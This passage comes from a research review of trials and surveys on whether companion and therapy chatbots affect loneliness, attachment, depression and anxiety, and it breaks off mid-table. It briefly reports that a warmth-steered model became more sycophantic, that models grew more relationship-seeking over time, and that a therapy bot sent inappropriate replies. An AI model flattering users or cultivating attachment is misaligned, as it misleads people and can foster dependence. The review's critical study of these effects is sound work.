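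The trial by Guingrich and Graziano found no significant effect on loneliness. Because its participants used Replika, the trial largely avoids the problem of a restrained chatbot. They used it 6.6 days a week on average, so the result wasn't due to people ignoring it. The analysis covered only the 155 people who finished the trial, fewer than 80 in each group, so it could have missed a small benefit or harm.

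The trial also found a gap between perceived and measured benefits. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike, for example by crediting it with feelings or consciousness, were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with others (a correlation of 0.71 on the last day, where 1 would be a perfect match). Yet they did not score any better on a standard questionnaire about their social lives.

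A third trial found a clear benefit. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, reports that Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo randomly assigned 120 severely lonely Chinese students to use Replika, which then ran on GPT-3, or to receive their college's usual support, which included mental health events and access to counselling. The Replika group was less lonely after one, three and five months, and also less socially anxious.

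The difference could have several causes. These students were much lonelier, so they had more to gain. They also followed a detailed plan in which they shared their feelings with Replika, completed psychological assessments and got help with their studies, which is more like a guided programme than casual chat. But they probably knew that the researchers hoped Replika would work, and the control group may have made little use of the counselling on offer. The result justifies a larger trial with severely lonely people, though it's too weak to outweigh the other two. De Freitas also cites a six-week trial in which a wellness app reduced students' loneliness, but the comparison group got no app.

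### Following people for a year

Trials that last a few weeks can't show what happens to people who use a companion chatbot for years, so researchers have had to rely on surveys of people who chose how much to use one.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Repeated surveys let researchers check whether changes in loneliness or in chatbot use tend to come first. If loneliness in January predicts more chatbot use in May, lonely people may be turning to chatbots. If chatbot use in January predicts more loneliness in May, the chatbots may be making people lonelier.

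They found both patterns when they measured loneliness with a single question about feeling emotionally isolated. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Elizabeth Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is a more stable trait, so a subtle influence would show up first in feelings of isolation. She may be right, but a single question is also less reliable than a full scale.

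Dunigan Folk told 404 Media that the links were small, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that only 979 of the 2,149 participants answered all four surveys. The surveys asked about big events such as breakups and house moves, but other things could still make a person both lonelier and more likely to use a chatbot. For instance, someone whose depression slowly worsens might stop seeing friends and start talking to a chatbot more.

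At any one time, 26% to 30% of the participants used chatbots socially, which could mean asking for advice on a life decision as well as looking for company. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have studied users of Character.AI, who have a much stronger interest in companionship. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports on a survey of 1,131 of these users, 237 of whom also donated chat histories totaling 464,687 messages. People who used the chatbots more for companionship had lower well-being. According to *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, the link was strongest among those who named companionship as their main reason for using them. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) adds that well-being was lower among people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from the chatbots.

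A single survey can't separate cause from effect, even with the donated chats, so some of the same researchers went back to Character.AI users about a year later. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started with 1,182 users, 439 of whom completed the second survey. One of its six well-being questions was about loneliness.

At the second survey, people who used the chatbots more intensively had slightly lower well-being than others who had started out with similar well-being. How intensively they had used them a year earlier had no significant direct link with their later well-being, although one would expect such a link if heavy use did lasting damage regardless of what people did afterwards. The main finding therefore links chatbot use and well-being at the same point in time, so it remains largely unclear whether one causes the other.

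### Do chatbots replace human contact?

Zhang and colleagues propose that chatbots lower well-being by taking up time that people would otherwise spend with each other. In the second survey, they asked participants how much time they spent with other people in person on an average day in the past week. Heavier chatbot users reported spending less time with others, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

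People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average reported spending 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people. One standard deviation more time with others was associated with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher. The size of this path is the product of the two links, −0.17 × 0.14, or about −0.02, which is tiny.

On the reported figures, lower in-person contact accounts for about a quarter of the link between chatbot use and well-being, although the abstract says it "mainly explained" the link. The part that runs through contact was −0.02, and a link of −0.06 remained after the researchers took contact into account. The remaining link was no longer statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it is zero.

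A bigger problem is that the researchers did not measure in-person contact in the first survey, so they can't tell whether it fell as chatbot use rose, as it would if chatbots were replacing human contact. Someone who moves to a city where they know nobody would also report little contact and a lot of chatbot use, even if the move reduced their contact before they started using the chatbot. Low mood could likewise keep people at home, where they have more time to chat with a character.

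Dropout also makes the results less certain. Nearly 63% of participants did not complete the second survey, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. People who used the chatbots intensively were less likely to return, and so were people with higher well-being. If many of the missing people were both heavy users and happy, the remaining sample would make heavy use look worse than it is. The researchers applied a statistical correction for dropout, but as they acknowledge, it can't account for differences they didn't measure.

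The experiments have mixed results. Zhao and colleagues found that people had more in-person contact when they gave up AI assistants, which suggests that chatbots can displace human contact. But most of those people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and companionship may work differently. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, Replika had no significant effect on social health. In the four-week trial by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, socialising did not differ significantly between types of conversation, but everyone used a chatbot, so the trial had no comparison group without one.

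A chatbot can also lead to more human contact. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who used AI to prepare for it were more likely to have the conversation than those who used AI for something unrelated.

Whether a companion chatbot reduces loneliness probably depends a lot on what it replaces. Half an hour with a Character.AI character might replace a phone call to a sister or half an hour of television. No study has yet tracked this closely enough to show which is more common among heavy users.

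### How a chatbot can help today and not over a year

The short-term and long-term findings can both be true because they concern different things. De Freitas and colleagues measured how lonely people felt right after a conversation, while the longer trials measured how lonely they felt in general. To take an invented example, if a conversation made someone 6 points less lonely for one hour, the average reduction over 16 waking hours would be less than 0.4 points, far too little for a questionnaire to detect. The hour of relief would still be real, and the person might well value it.

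People may also feel cared for by a chatbot but remain lonely because they still want human friends. Loneliness is usually defined as a gap between the relationships people have and the ones they want. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed a survey of 467 people who used AI socially and sorted them into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those who felt intimately bonded with it. The closer groups felt much more cared for and connected in their relationship with the AI, but closeness was only weakly linked to loneliness.

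This would explain why a chatbot has no lasting effect. Lasting harm would require something more, such as people spending less time with others. Folk compares chatbots to "social junk food", which is pleasant in the moment but less nourishing than human relationships. By relieving loneliness, a chatbot might also make people less motivated to look for company, but the limited evidence suggests the opposite. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game group after one and two weeks, though the difference had disappeared by the third.

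Chatbot use and loneliness could also be linked even if chatbots do no harm. In her interview with Hepburn, Li compares the chatbot to a painkiller, which relieves a symptom without curing its cause. People who take painkillers are in more pain on average than people who don't, even when the pills work, because they take them for pain. The year-long studies try to account for this by adjusting for people's earlier loneliness or well-being, but they can't fully adjust for loneliness that was already getting worse. To separate relief from harm, researchers would need to randomly assign lonely people to several months with or without a companion chatbot and measure their time with other people throughout.

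## Does attachment to a chatbot grow even when well-being does not?

Attachment to a chatbot can grow even when well-being does not. In a four-week trial with about 2,000 British adults, Kirk and colleagues found that people who talked to a friendly chatbot were sadder when the conversations ended than people who talked to a businesslike one. They were also keener to seek AI companionship in future. Yet they did no better on measures of depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. The differences in attachment were fairly small, and the friendly chatbot did not measurably reduce average well-being within the month.

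### Liking and wanting

People usually want things about as much as they enjoy them, but psychologists treat liking and wanting as separate processes. Liking is the pleasure something gives, while wanting is the motivation that draws a person's attention to it and prompts them to seek it out. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* gives addiction as the clearest case of wanting without liking, since a person can want a drug intensely long after it has stopped giving pleasure.

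According to one influential theory, repeated use of a drug makes people want it more but does not make them like it more. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* argues that liking need not fall as an addiction develops, as some critics have assumed it must, because wanting only has to grow more than liking does. A milder, everyday version might be someone who checks their phone more often than last year but enjoys it no more.

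Kirk and colleagues applied the distinction to chatbots. They measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, or how sad people felt at the end of each week that their conversations were over. This only loosely matches wanting, because a person can be sad that a conversation is over without feeling any urge to start another.

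### How to make a model warmer or colder

The researchers needed chatbots that differed in warmth and as little else as possible. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download and alter. An LLM processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations to push the model's replies in a chosen direction. Kirk and colleagues made their steering vector in three steps.

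1. They used language models to write about 16,000 training examples, each with two possible replies to the same message. The relationship-seeking reply might joke, claim to have feelings or share something "personal". The relationship-avoiding reply was formal and impersonal.
2. A training procedure then searched for a vector that made the warm replies more probable when added to the activations at layer 31, and the cold replies more probable when subtracted. The model itself stayed the same.
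3. During each conversation, the software added the vector in a chosen dose, written λ (lambda): new activations = old activations + λ × vector.

As an invented example, suppose the activations are (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and the vector is (0.4, 0.2, −0.1). A dose of λ = 0.5 gives (2.2, −0.9, 0.45), and a dose of −0.5 gives (1.8, −1.1, 0.55). The real lists contain thousands of numbers. The later layers work from the altered numbers, which makes the reply slightly warmer or colder. The trial used five doses: −1, −0.5, 0 (ordinary Llama), 0.5 and 1.

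The researchers steered the model instead of writing "be friendly" in its instructions because users can persuade a model to ignore its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of warmth, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. In a preliminary experiment, 297 people confirmed that stronger steering made the replies feel warmer and that the replies still made sense.

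The vector also raised the model's score on a test of sycophancy, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. People may therefore have liked the warm versions partly because those versions agreed with them more.

### A month of conversations

Of the 2,028 adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the final session. Participants talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. They were randomly assigned to models that differed in warmth and in whether they remembered earlier conversations, and to discuss either their own emotional lives or British government policy. In a separate trial, 1,506 people from the same pool had one session, and about 87% of them answered a follow-up survey a month later, with no further conversations in between.

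The main analysis compared everyone who had a warm version (λ above 0) with everyone who had a cold one (λ below 0). The table's first seven rows are in points on 0-to-100 scales, and the last two are in standard deviations (SD).

| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
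| Separation distress | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Reliance on it | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
| Social health after four weeks | 0.04 SD (not significant) |

In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Boredom with the warm versions accounts for only about half of this change. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, or only about 3 points out of 100 over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session.

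Separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions of the chatbot, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the final week. Each week, participants reported whether they were sad that their conversations were finished "this week", but in the final week the conversations were ending permanently. The rise may therefore partly reflect the approaching end rather than attachment that grew all month.

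The researchers also looked for signs of attachment in people's behavior. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down, and that they could leave immediately or stay to say goodbye for no extra pay. Overall, 44% stayed. Politeness probably explains some of this, but those who said goodbye also reported much more separation distress (66 points against 36). The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as in the single-session trial, though the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials. Warmth made little difference on average, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

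Human friendships also become less exciting as people grow more attached, and people don't usually consider that a problem. Kirk and colleagues worry because users' sense of being understood, which should deepen in a friendship, fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with warmer versions of the chatbot. Over the month as a whole, though, people with warm versions still felt more understood.

### One person in four or five

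Averages can hide different reactions, so the researchers sorted people by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down over the month.

- 45.2% liked the chatbot more and wanted it more.
- 18.1% liked it less and wanted it less.
- 13.8% liked it more but wanted it less.
- 23.0% liked it less but wanted it more, which the researchers call a sign of dependency formation.

For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person ended up in the last group, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The difference was about 9 points between people who discussed their emotions with a warm version and people who discussed politics with a cold one.

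"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. The sorting used only the direction of each person's trends, so it counts people whose liking fell and whose sadness rose only slightly. The final week's question also pushed the sadness trend up for many people. The pattern was common even with the cold versions, which few people would expect to be addictive. The difference between the groups is better evidence than the 23%, because both groups answered the same questions on the same schedule.

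### No lasting gain from warmth

The researchers combined scales for depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connection into two scores, emotional health and social health. The 95% interval for the effect of warmth was −0.05 to 0.05 SD on emotional health and −0.02 to 0.10 SD on social health. Both intervals exclude even what is conventionally considered a small effect. People felt about 2.5 points more positive just after talking to a warm version of the chatbot than after talking to a cold one, but this difference shrank over the month.

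The topic of conversation affected emotional health slightly more than the chatbot's warmth did. People who discussed their emotions had marginally worse emotional health at the end of the month than people who discussed politics (−0.06 SD). Compared with the single-session trial, emotional conversations made almost no difference (0.01 SD), while political ones were associated with slightly better emotional health (0.09 SD). So talking about feelings probably did no harm, but it may have replaced something a little more beneficial. Similarly, in the British advice trial, talking about a problem was no better than talking about a hobby.

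The abstract's claim that four weeks of AI use "conferred no discernible benefit to psychosocial health" is a bit too broad. The randomised comparison shows that a warm chatbot was no better than a cold one. Judging whether either was better than no chatbot requires a comparison with the single-session trial. In that comparison, assignment was not random, and the political conversations did seem to help a little.

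### Moderate warmth was the most appealing

Engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship were all highest at a moderate dose of warmth (λ = 0.5) and lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. People may be charmed by a chatbot that shows an interest in their day but put off by one that gushes or describes its own childhood. The trial tested only five doses, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

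Ordinary chatbots may be approaching the most appealing level of relationship-seeking. The researchers gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had GPT-4.1 grade how relationship-seeking each reply was, on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median 2025 model scored about the same as Llama at λ = 0.28, between the ordinary version and the most appealing one. GPT-4.1's grades may not match what people would notice, but the human ratings in the preliminary experiment make it likely that the scale measures something real.

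Kirk and colleagues suggest that the way developers train models could explain the trend. Developers often collect people's preferences after a single short conversation, when the warm versions had their 11-point advantage. Someone who chose between the same versions after a month would see less reason to prefer the warm one. The trial did not test this explanation, but it makes sense, and it could be true even if no company set out to make users dependent.

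### Heavier users did worse in the MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI studied the same question by randomly assigning 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with it. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot over four weeks. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for emotional needs to the point of being distressed without it or neglecting other relationships.

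Neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, emphasized that participants were less lonely on average after the study, especially those with the engaging voice. The revised abstract no longer emphasizes this. Because every participant used a chatbot, a fall in loneliness over the month would not show that the chatbot caused it.

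This doesn't necessarily conflict with the British trial, where warmth did increase attachment. Kirk and colleagues compared warm versions with deliberately cold ones, which differ much more than two voices do. They also had about twice as many participants and asked different questions.

The result that made headlines was that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. This is a correlation, even though the trial was randomised, because participants were randomly assigned a way of talking to the chatbot but decided for themselves how long to use it. Heavier use could have made people lonelier but, as with the year-long surveys, people having a bad month may have turned to the chatbot more.

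The researchers adjusted for people's starting scores, but that can't account for what happened to them during the month. The link between heavier use and both emotional dependence and problematic use is also partly circular, since people who find a chatbot hard to stop using will use it more almost by definition.

Participants also spent little time chatting, averaging just over five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. A few extra minutes probably wouldn't do much damage, but the trial provides little evidence about people who chat for hours. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* reports that Cathy Mengying Fang herself has warned against concluding that more use necessarily causes harm. A trial that randomly assigned people to 5 or 60 minutes a day would be a much better test of whether more use causes harm.

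### How attachment develops outside these trials

Some of the attachment seems to come from the user rather than the chatbot. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already used AI companions talk once a week to a chatbot with no special personality. At first they saw it differently from their own companion, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. People who have learned to treat one chatbot as a companion may quickly do the same with another. The study didn't include people without AI companions, so it can't show how quickly a newcomer would come to see a chatbot as a companion.

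The year-long study of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues suggests that intensive use and use for companionship can reinforce each other. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and shared more about themselves with them. Those who started out wanting companionship later used them more intensively. But 108 of the 439 people who answered the second survey had stopped using Character.AI, and those who had wanted companionship at the start were no less likely to stop.

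Guingrich and Graziano directly tested whether a companion chatbot is habit-forming. Four weeks after their trial of Replika and word games, they asked people whether they had kept up their assigned activity. The word games proved more habit-forming, according to De Freitas. This was a tough comparison for Replika because the games were Wordle and other New York Times puzzles, which reward daily play. The result also doesn't rule out a strong attachment in a few people. Still, if three weeks with a companion chatbot usually created a craving, Replika would probably have come out ahead.

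### Is attachment without benefit a harm?

A person can be attached to something that does not improve their questionnaire scores. Football fans are sad when the season ends, and few people would call that a disorder, even if following a team did not change their depression scores. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 93% of participants said they enjoyed taking part. If people enjoy ten minutes a day with a chatbot and miss it a little afterwards, it seems odd to say it harmed them.

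Clinical dependence is much more serious than a six-point rise on a scale of sadness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes emotional dependence as involving intense craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings. It cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Dependence is also difficult to measure. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' own accounts of being dependent on AI did not match some existing scales well.

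Some users value the attachment itself. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, including Replika, ChatGPT and Character.AI. Participants said the relationships had made them feel better, eased symptoms of mental health disorders and taught them social skills. Some had become more willing to wait for a human partner who would treat them well. But participants also said the relationship had left them less interested in dating people, and compared it to a drug they could not quit, though six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the interviews. Because the study included only 16 people, all volunteers, it cannot show how common these experiences are.

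The concern is that attachment makes it harder to stop using a chatbot when stopping would be better. Someone who feels they need a chatbot, rather than merely enjoying it, might keep talking to it when a friend calls, and could slowly lose the friend. Kirk and colleagues think displacement describes this risk better than addiction does. Their trial did not detect displacement, since social health was no worse with the warm versions, but participants used the chatbot for only 5 to 10 minutes a day, which left plenty of time for friends.

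Attachment also gives the company that runs the chatbot some power over the user, because the company can change the chatbot's personality, raise the price or shut it down. Some of Chen and Hiniker's participants came into conflict with their AI partners when new safety restrictions disrupted the relationship. The four-week trial can't show how much such a loss hurts, because participants filled in the well-being questionnaires before they said goodbye to the chatbot.

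## Do therapy and wellness chatbots reduce depression and anxiety?

Compared with no treatment, chatbots built for mental health tend to reduce depression by a small to medium amount. In the largest trial, the benefit was still present after six months. Results for anxiety are less consistent. In two recent trials, an LLM-based therapy chatbot did no better than a digital workbook or ordinary ChatGPT. These findings give people some reason to try a therapy chatbot if they would otherwise get no help, but little reason to switch from a workbook or ChatGPT.

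### Woebot and Tess

Woebot launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017 and taught CBT techniques through scripted conversations. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) summarises an early trial in which 70 American students spent two weeks with either Woebot or an e-book. The Woebot users ended up less depressed than the e-book group (d = 0.44) but not significantly less anxious. A similar trial tested Tess, a text-message chatbot, with 75 students over two to four weeks. Tess reduced both depression and anxiety more than an e-book did.

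These trials were small and short, and participants given an e-book could easily ignore it. Woebot's benefit also depended on the questionnaire. In a later six-week trial with 192 women who had recently given birth, the Woebot group improved more on the PHQ-9 than women who got usual care, but the groups did not differ significantly on the Edinburgh scale, a questionnaire designed for depression around childbirth.

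Woebot Health shut down its app on 30 June 2025. The company's founder, Alison Darcy, told Aguilar (2025, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*) that it did so because meeting the requirements of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was expensive and difficult. She also thinks AI is moving faster than the FDA can regulate it (STAT, 2025, *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down*). Four years earlier, the FDA had given the company's treatment for postpartum depression "breakthrough" status (HLTH, 2025, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*).

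The company had also begun to test a version that wrote its own replies. Campellone, Flom and colleagues, all employees of Woebot Health, report on that exploratory trial in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*. So Woebot's closure was not the result of trials showing that it failed. But people can no longer use one of the chatbots with the longest research record, and the LLM-based products replacing it have a much shorter one.

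### Therabot compared with a waiting list

Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot by further training an LLM on therapy dialogues selected by experts. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues tested it with 210 American adults who had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) calls this the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot. For four weeks, 106 participants used Therabot, with a daily reminder, while the other 104 waited for access. The users could then continue without reminders until a final survey in week eight.

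The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that after four weeks, depression had fallen by 6.1 points on the PHQ-9 in the Therabot group and by 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points. Therabot's advantage of about 3.5 points lasted for a month after the reminders stopped.

Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives the most widely quoted figure, an average 51% reduction in depressive symptoms among chatbot users. A large part of that reduction would probably have happened without the chatbot, because by week eight people still waiting to use it had improved more than half as much as people who had it.

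Im and Woo report a large effect on depression (d ≈ 0.85). Dividing the 3.5-point difference at week four by the spread of people's changes (about 6.1 points) gives a medium effect of 0.58, so whether the effect counts as large depends partly on how it is calculated. The effects on anxiety (0.84) and on worries about weight (0.82) were also large at week four, but both estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for anxiety runs from 0.38 (fairly small) to 1.30 (very large).

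Participants sent Therabot an average of 260 messages on 24 days and spent 6.2 hours with it, about as long as seven weekly therapy sessions. Only seven people left the study. Few apps keep people this engaged, and a month of steady use gives a treatment a fair chance to work.

Staff also read every reply after Therabot sent it. They contacted participants 15 times because of safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Information for Practice's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* raises the question of whether this monitoring affected the results. The monitoring's direct effect was probably small, since staff made only about one contact per thousand user messages. But some participants may have felt safer or better cared for because people were watching, and the trial can't show how well Therabot would work without monitoring.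 Heinz and Jacobson themselves warn that generative AI can endanger people in a crisis if no clinician oversees it.

The waiting list is a bigger source of uncertainty, because expectation could account for some of the 3.5 points. About a quarter of the participants were also getting other treatment, so some users had Therabot alongside ordinary care rather than instead of it.

*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care With AI-Enhanced Group Cognitive Behavioral* cites a waitlist trial in students by Yokotani and colleagues, in which a therapy chatbot reduced anxiety more than waiting did. The benefit was still present four weeks later.

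### Flourish made students happier but not less depressed

Most people who download a wellness app are less ill than Therabot's users were, so they have less room to improve. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested an app called Flourish with 486 undergraduates at three American colleges in autumn 2024. Its chatbot, Sunnie, which runs on several LLMs, asks how the user feels, discusses it briefly and suggests an activity, such as writing in a journal or complimenting someone. The trial was partly meant to test whether the app could protect students from the usual decline in well-being over a term.

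The researchers randomly assigned students to six weeks with the Flourish app or to a waiting list. Students with the app used it on three or four days a week, for a total of about 5 to 20 minutes. By week six they reported more positive moods than the waiting group (d = 0.33). Loneliness fell in both groups, but slightly faster with the app. Mindfulness and a broad measure of flourishing declined in the waiting group and stayed steady in the app group.

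Depression, anxiety, stress and negative moods did not change significantly. Cachia and colleagues attribute this to light use and to the students not being a clinical sample. That is reasonable, since people with few symptoms have little room to improve. But the trial therefore provides no evidence that Flourish treats depression.

The positive findings are tentative too. Six of the main measures improved significantly more with the app over time, but five of them had p-values between 0.03 and 0.05. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the app had no effect, and results this close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 often fail to reappear in a second trial. The researchers also acknowledge that students who knew they had received a well-being app may have rated their well-being more generously.

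### Six months with an app in Mexico

The best evidence that such an app can help comes from a Mexican trial with nearly 2,000 women, run by economists who declare no financial ties to the app's maker. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) studied Mindsurf, a commercial app that combines an AI chatbot with a mood diary, guided exercises and self-assessments. The chatbot uses CBT techniques to hold open conversations with users and to direct them to suitable exercises.

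The researchers used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to recruit 1,964 women aged 18 to 50 with at least mild distress and low or middle incomes. They randomly assigned 983 to get free access straight away and 981 to get it after six months. They surveyed both groups after one, two and six months, with response rates of 95%, 94% and 82%.

| | After 1 month | After 2 months | After 6 months |
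|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the app group in overall mental health | about 0.30 SD | about 0.30 SD | 0.25 SD |
| Share of the app group who used the app that week | 56% | 36% | 10% |
| Extra share of the app group who had seen a therapist in the past month | 3 percentage points | 5 percentage points | 8 percentage points |

The overall score combines depression, anxiety, stress and well-being. Depression alone improved by 0.31 SD after one month and 0.27 SD after six, and anxiety by about 0.20 SD throughout. These are small to medium effects. For depression, the improvement was about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 24. Even so, 50% of the app group had at least moderate depression over the whole trial, compared with 62% of the control group, a difference of about one woman in eight.

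Severe depression was also 2.7 percentage points less common in the app group, and severe anxiety was 2.3 points less common. The researchers could not read the conversations, and these figures could miss a rare bad outcome, but the app clearly did not cause severe distress in large numbers of women.

The benefit lasted even though nine in ten women had stopped using the app and average use over six months was only about four hours. Angelucci and colleagues think the women learned habits early on and kept them. After two and six months, the app group did more of what the app recommends, such as breathing exercises, setting boundaries and keeping to a sleep routine. They also slept about ten minutes longer a night. Half of the app group, chosen at random, lost full access after three months and did as well as those who kept it for six, which supports the idea that continued use was unnecessary.

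Women with the app were about 35% more likely than the control group to have seen a psychologist, psychiatrist or therapist in the past month. The app seems to have increased the use of therapy, mainly among women with moderate or severe distress, whereas many people worry that chatbots will draw patients away from it. The researchers suggest that the app made symptoms manageable enough for these women to seek help. But some women in the control group may have put off seeing a therapist because they knew they would get the app later, which would widen the gap even if the app led no one to seek therapy. The researchers estimate that the extra therapy explains at most 5% of the improvement in symptoms.

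Everyone knew who had the app, so expectations could have affected these results too. The researchers checked for this more carefully than most. They told a randomly chosen subset of women what they hoped to find, and this did not increase the effect. The effect was also no larger among women who had shown a stronger tendency to give socially desirable answers. These checks make it unlikely that the six-month difference is explained by women wanting to please the researchers, but they can't rule out that disappointment at not getting the app affected the control group.

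The trial shows that access to Mindsurf helped, but not how much the chatbot contributed, because nobody got the exercises and the diary without the chatbot.

### The same exercises as a chatbot and as a workbook

*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to isolating the chatbot's effect. The trial tested Limbic Care, an app that delivers CBT exercises as a conversation. The app uses LLMs and separate software that checks users' messages for signs of a crisis and checks replies before users see them. The control group received the same course of exercises in a digital workbook with text, pictures and blank boxes, made by therapists at the company behind the app.

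The 540 participants were American adults with raised anxiety or depression scores who were not in therapy. They chose a course on low mood, worry or sleep, and the researchers encouraged them to use it four times a week for six weeks. Participants earned money for answering surveys but not for using the app or the workbook, so the usage figures reflect how much people wanted to use them.

| Average over six weeks | Limbic Care | Workbook |
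|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Total time | 61 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Time in the final week | 5.2 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Fall in anxiety (GAD-7) | 2.5 points | 3.1 points |
| Fall in depression (PHQ-9) | 2.7 points | 2.7 points |

People spent almost four times as long with the chatbot as with the workbook, though some workbook users read a printed copy, which the software could not track. They also found the chatbot easier to use and more personal. Yet depression fell by the same amount in both groups. Anxiety fell slightly more in the workbook group, but that group started out somewhat more anxious, and the rates of improvement did not differ significantly. Based on the reported intervals, any difference between the groups over the six weeks was probably less than one point on either scale.

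The researchers had expected the extra engagement to produce a greater improvement, but it did not. Perhaps a small amount of CBT is enough, and both formats supplied it. Or perhaps neither format had much effect, and people got better for reasons unrelated to treatment, such as regression to the mean. The trial had no untreated group, so we can't tell which explanation is right. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the improvement was larger than people on waiting lists usually show. But people on the waiting list in the Therabot trial improved by 2.6 points on the PHQ-9 in only four weeks, almost exactly as much as these participants did in six. (They were more depressed to begin with, so they had more room to improve.) It is also hard to believe that 16 minutes with a workbook, spread over six weeks, caused most of the improvement.

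The researchers also point out that people who spent more time with either tool improved faster. This could be self-selection, as could the better scores of people who followed GPT-4o's advice in the British trial. Anxiety also fell more among people who completed more of Limbic Care's "guided sessions", in which the chatbot explores a problem and then picks a suitable exercise. But nobody was assigned to complete more sessions, so this could be self-selection too.

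Im and Woo describe an earlier, non-randomised study of 244 patients in group therapy in England's National Health Service. Recovery was 25 percentage points more common among those who used Limbic Care. The later trial found no advantage. The app may work better alongside a human therapist, which is how these patients used it. But the patients who chose to use it may also have been more likely to recover anyway.

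### A therapy chatbot compared with ChatGPT

Most people who want emotional support from AI go to a general-purpose assistant, so a specialised product needs to work better than a general one. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, one of the few trials to do so. Their therapy chatbot, ChatMind, uses solution-focused therapy, in which the user describes what they want to change and then works out a small step towards it.

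The researchers recruited 185 English-speaking adults and included 147 of them in the analysis. Three times a week for three weeks, 44 people had a session with ChatMind and 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. The remaining 43 only filled in the questionnaires. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and switched to the smaller GPT-4o mini when users reached their message limit.

| Compared with questionnaires only | ChatMind | ChatGPT |
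|---|---|---|
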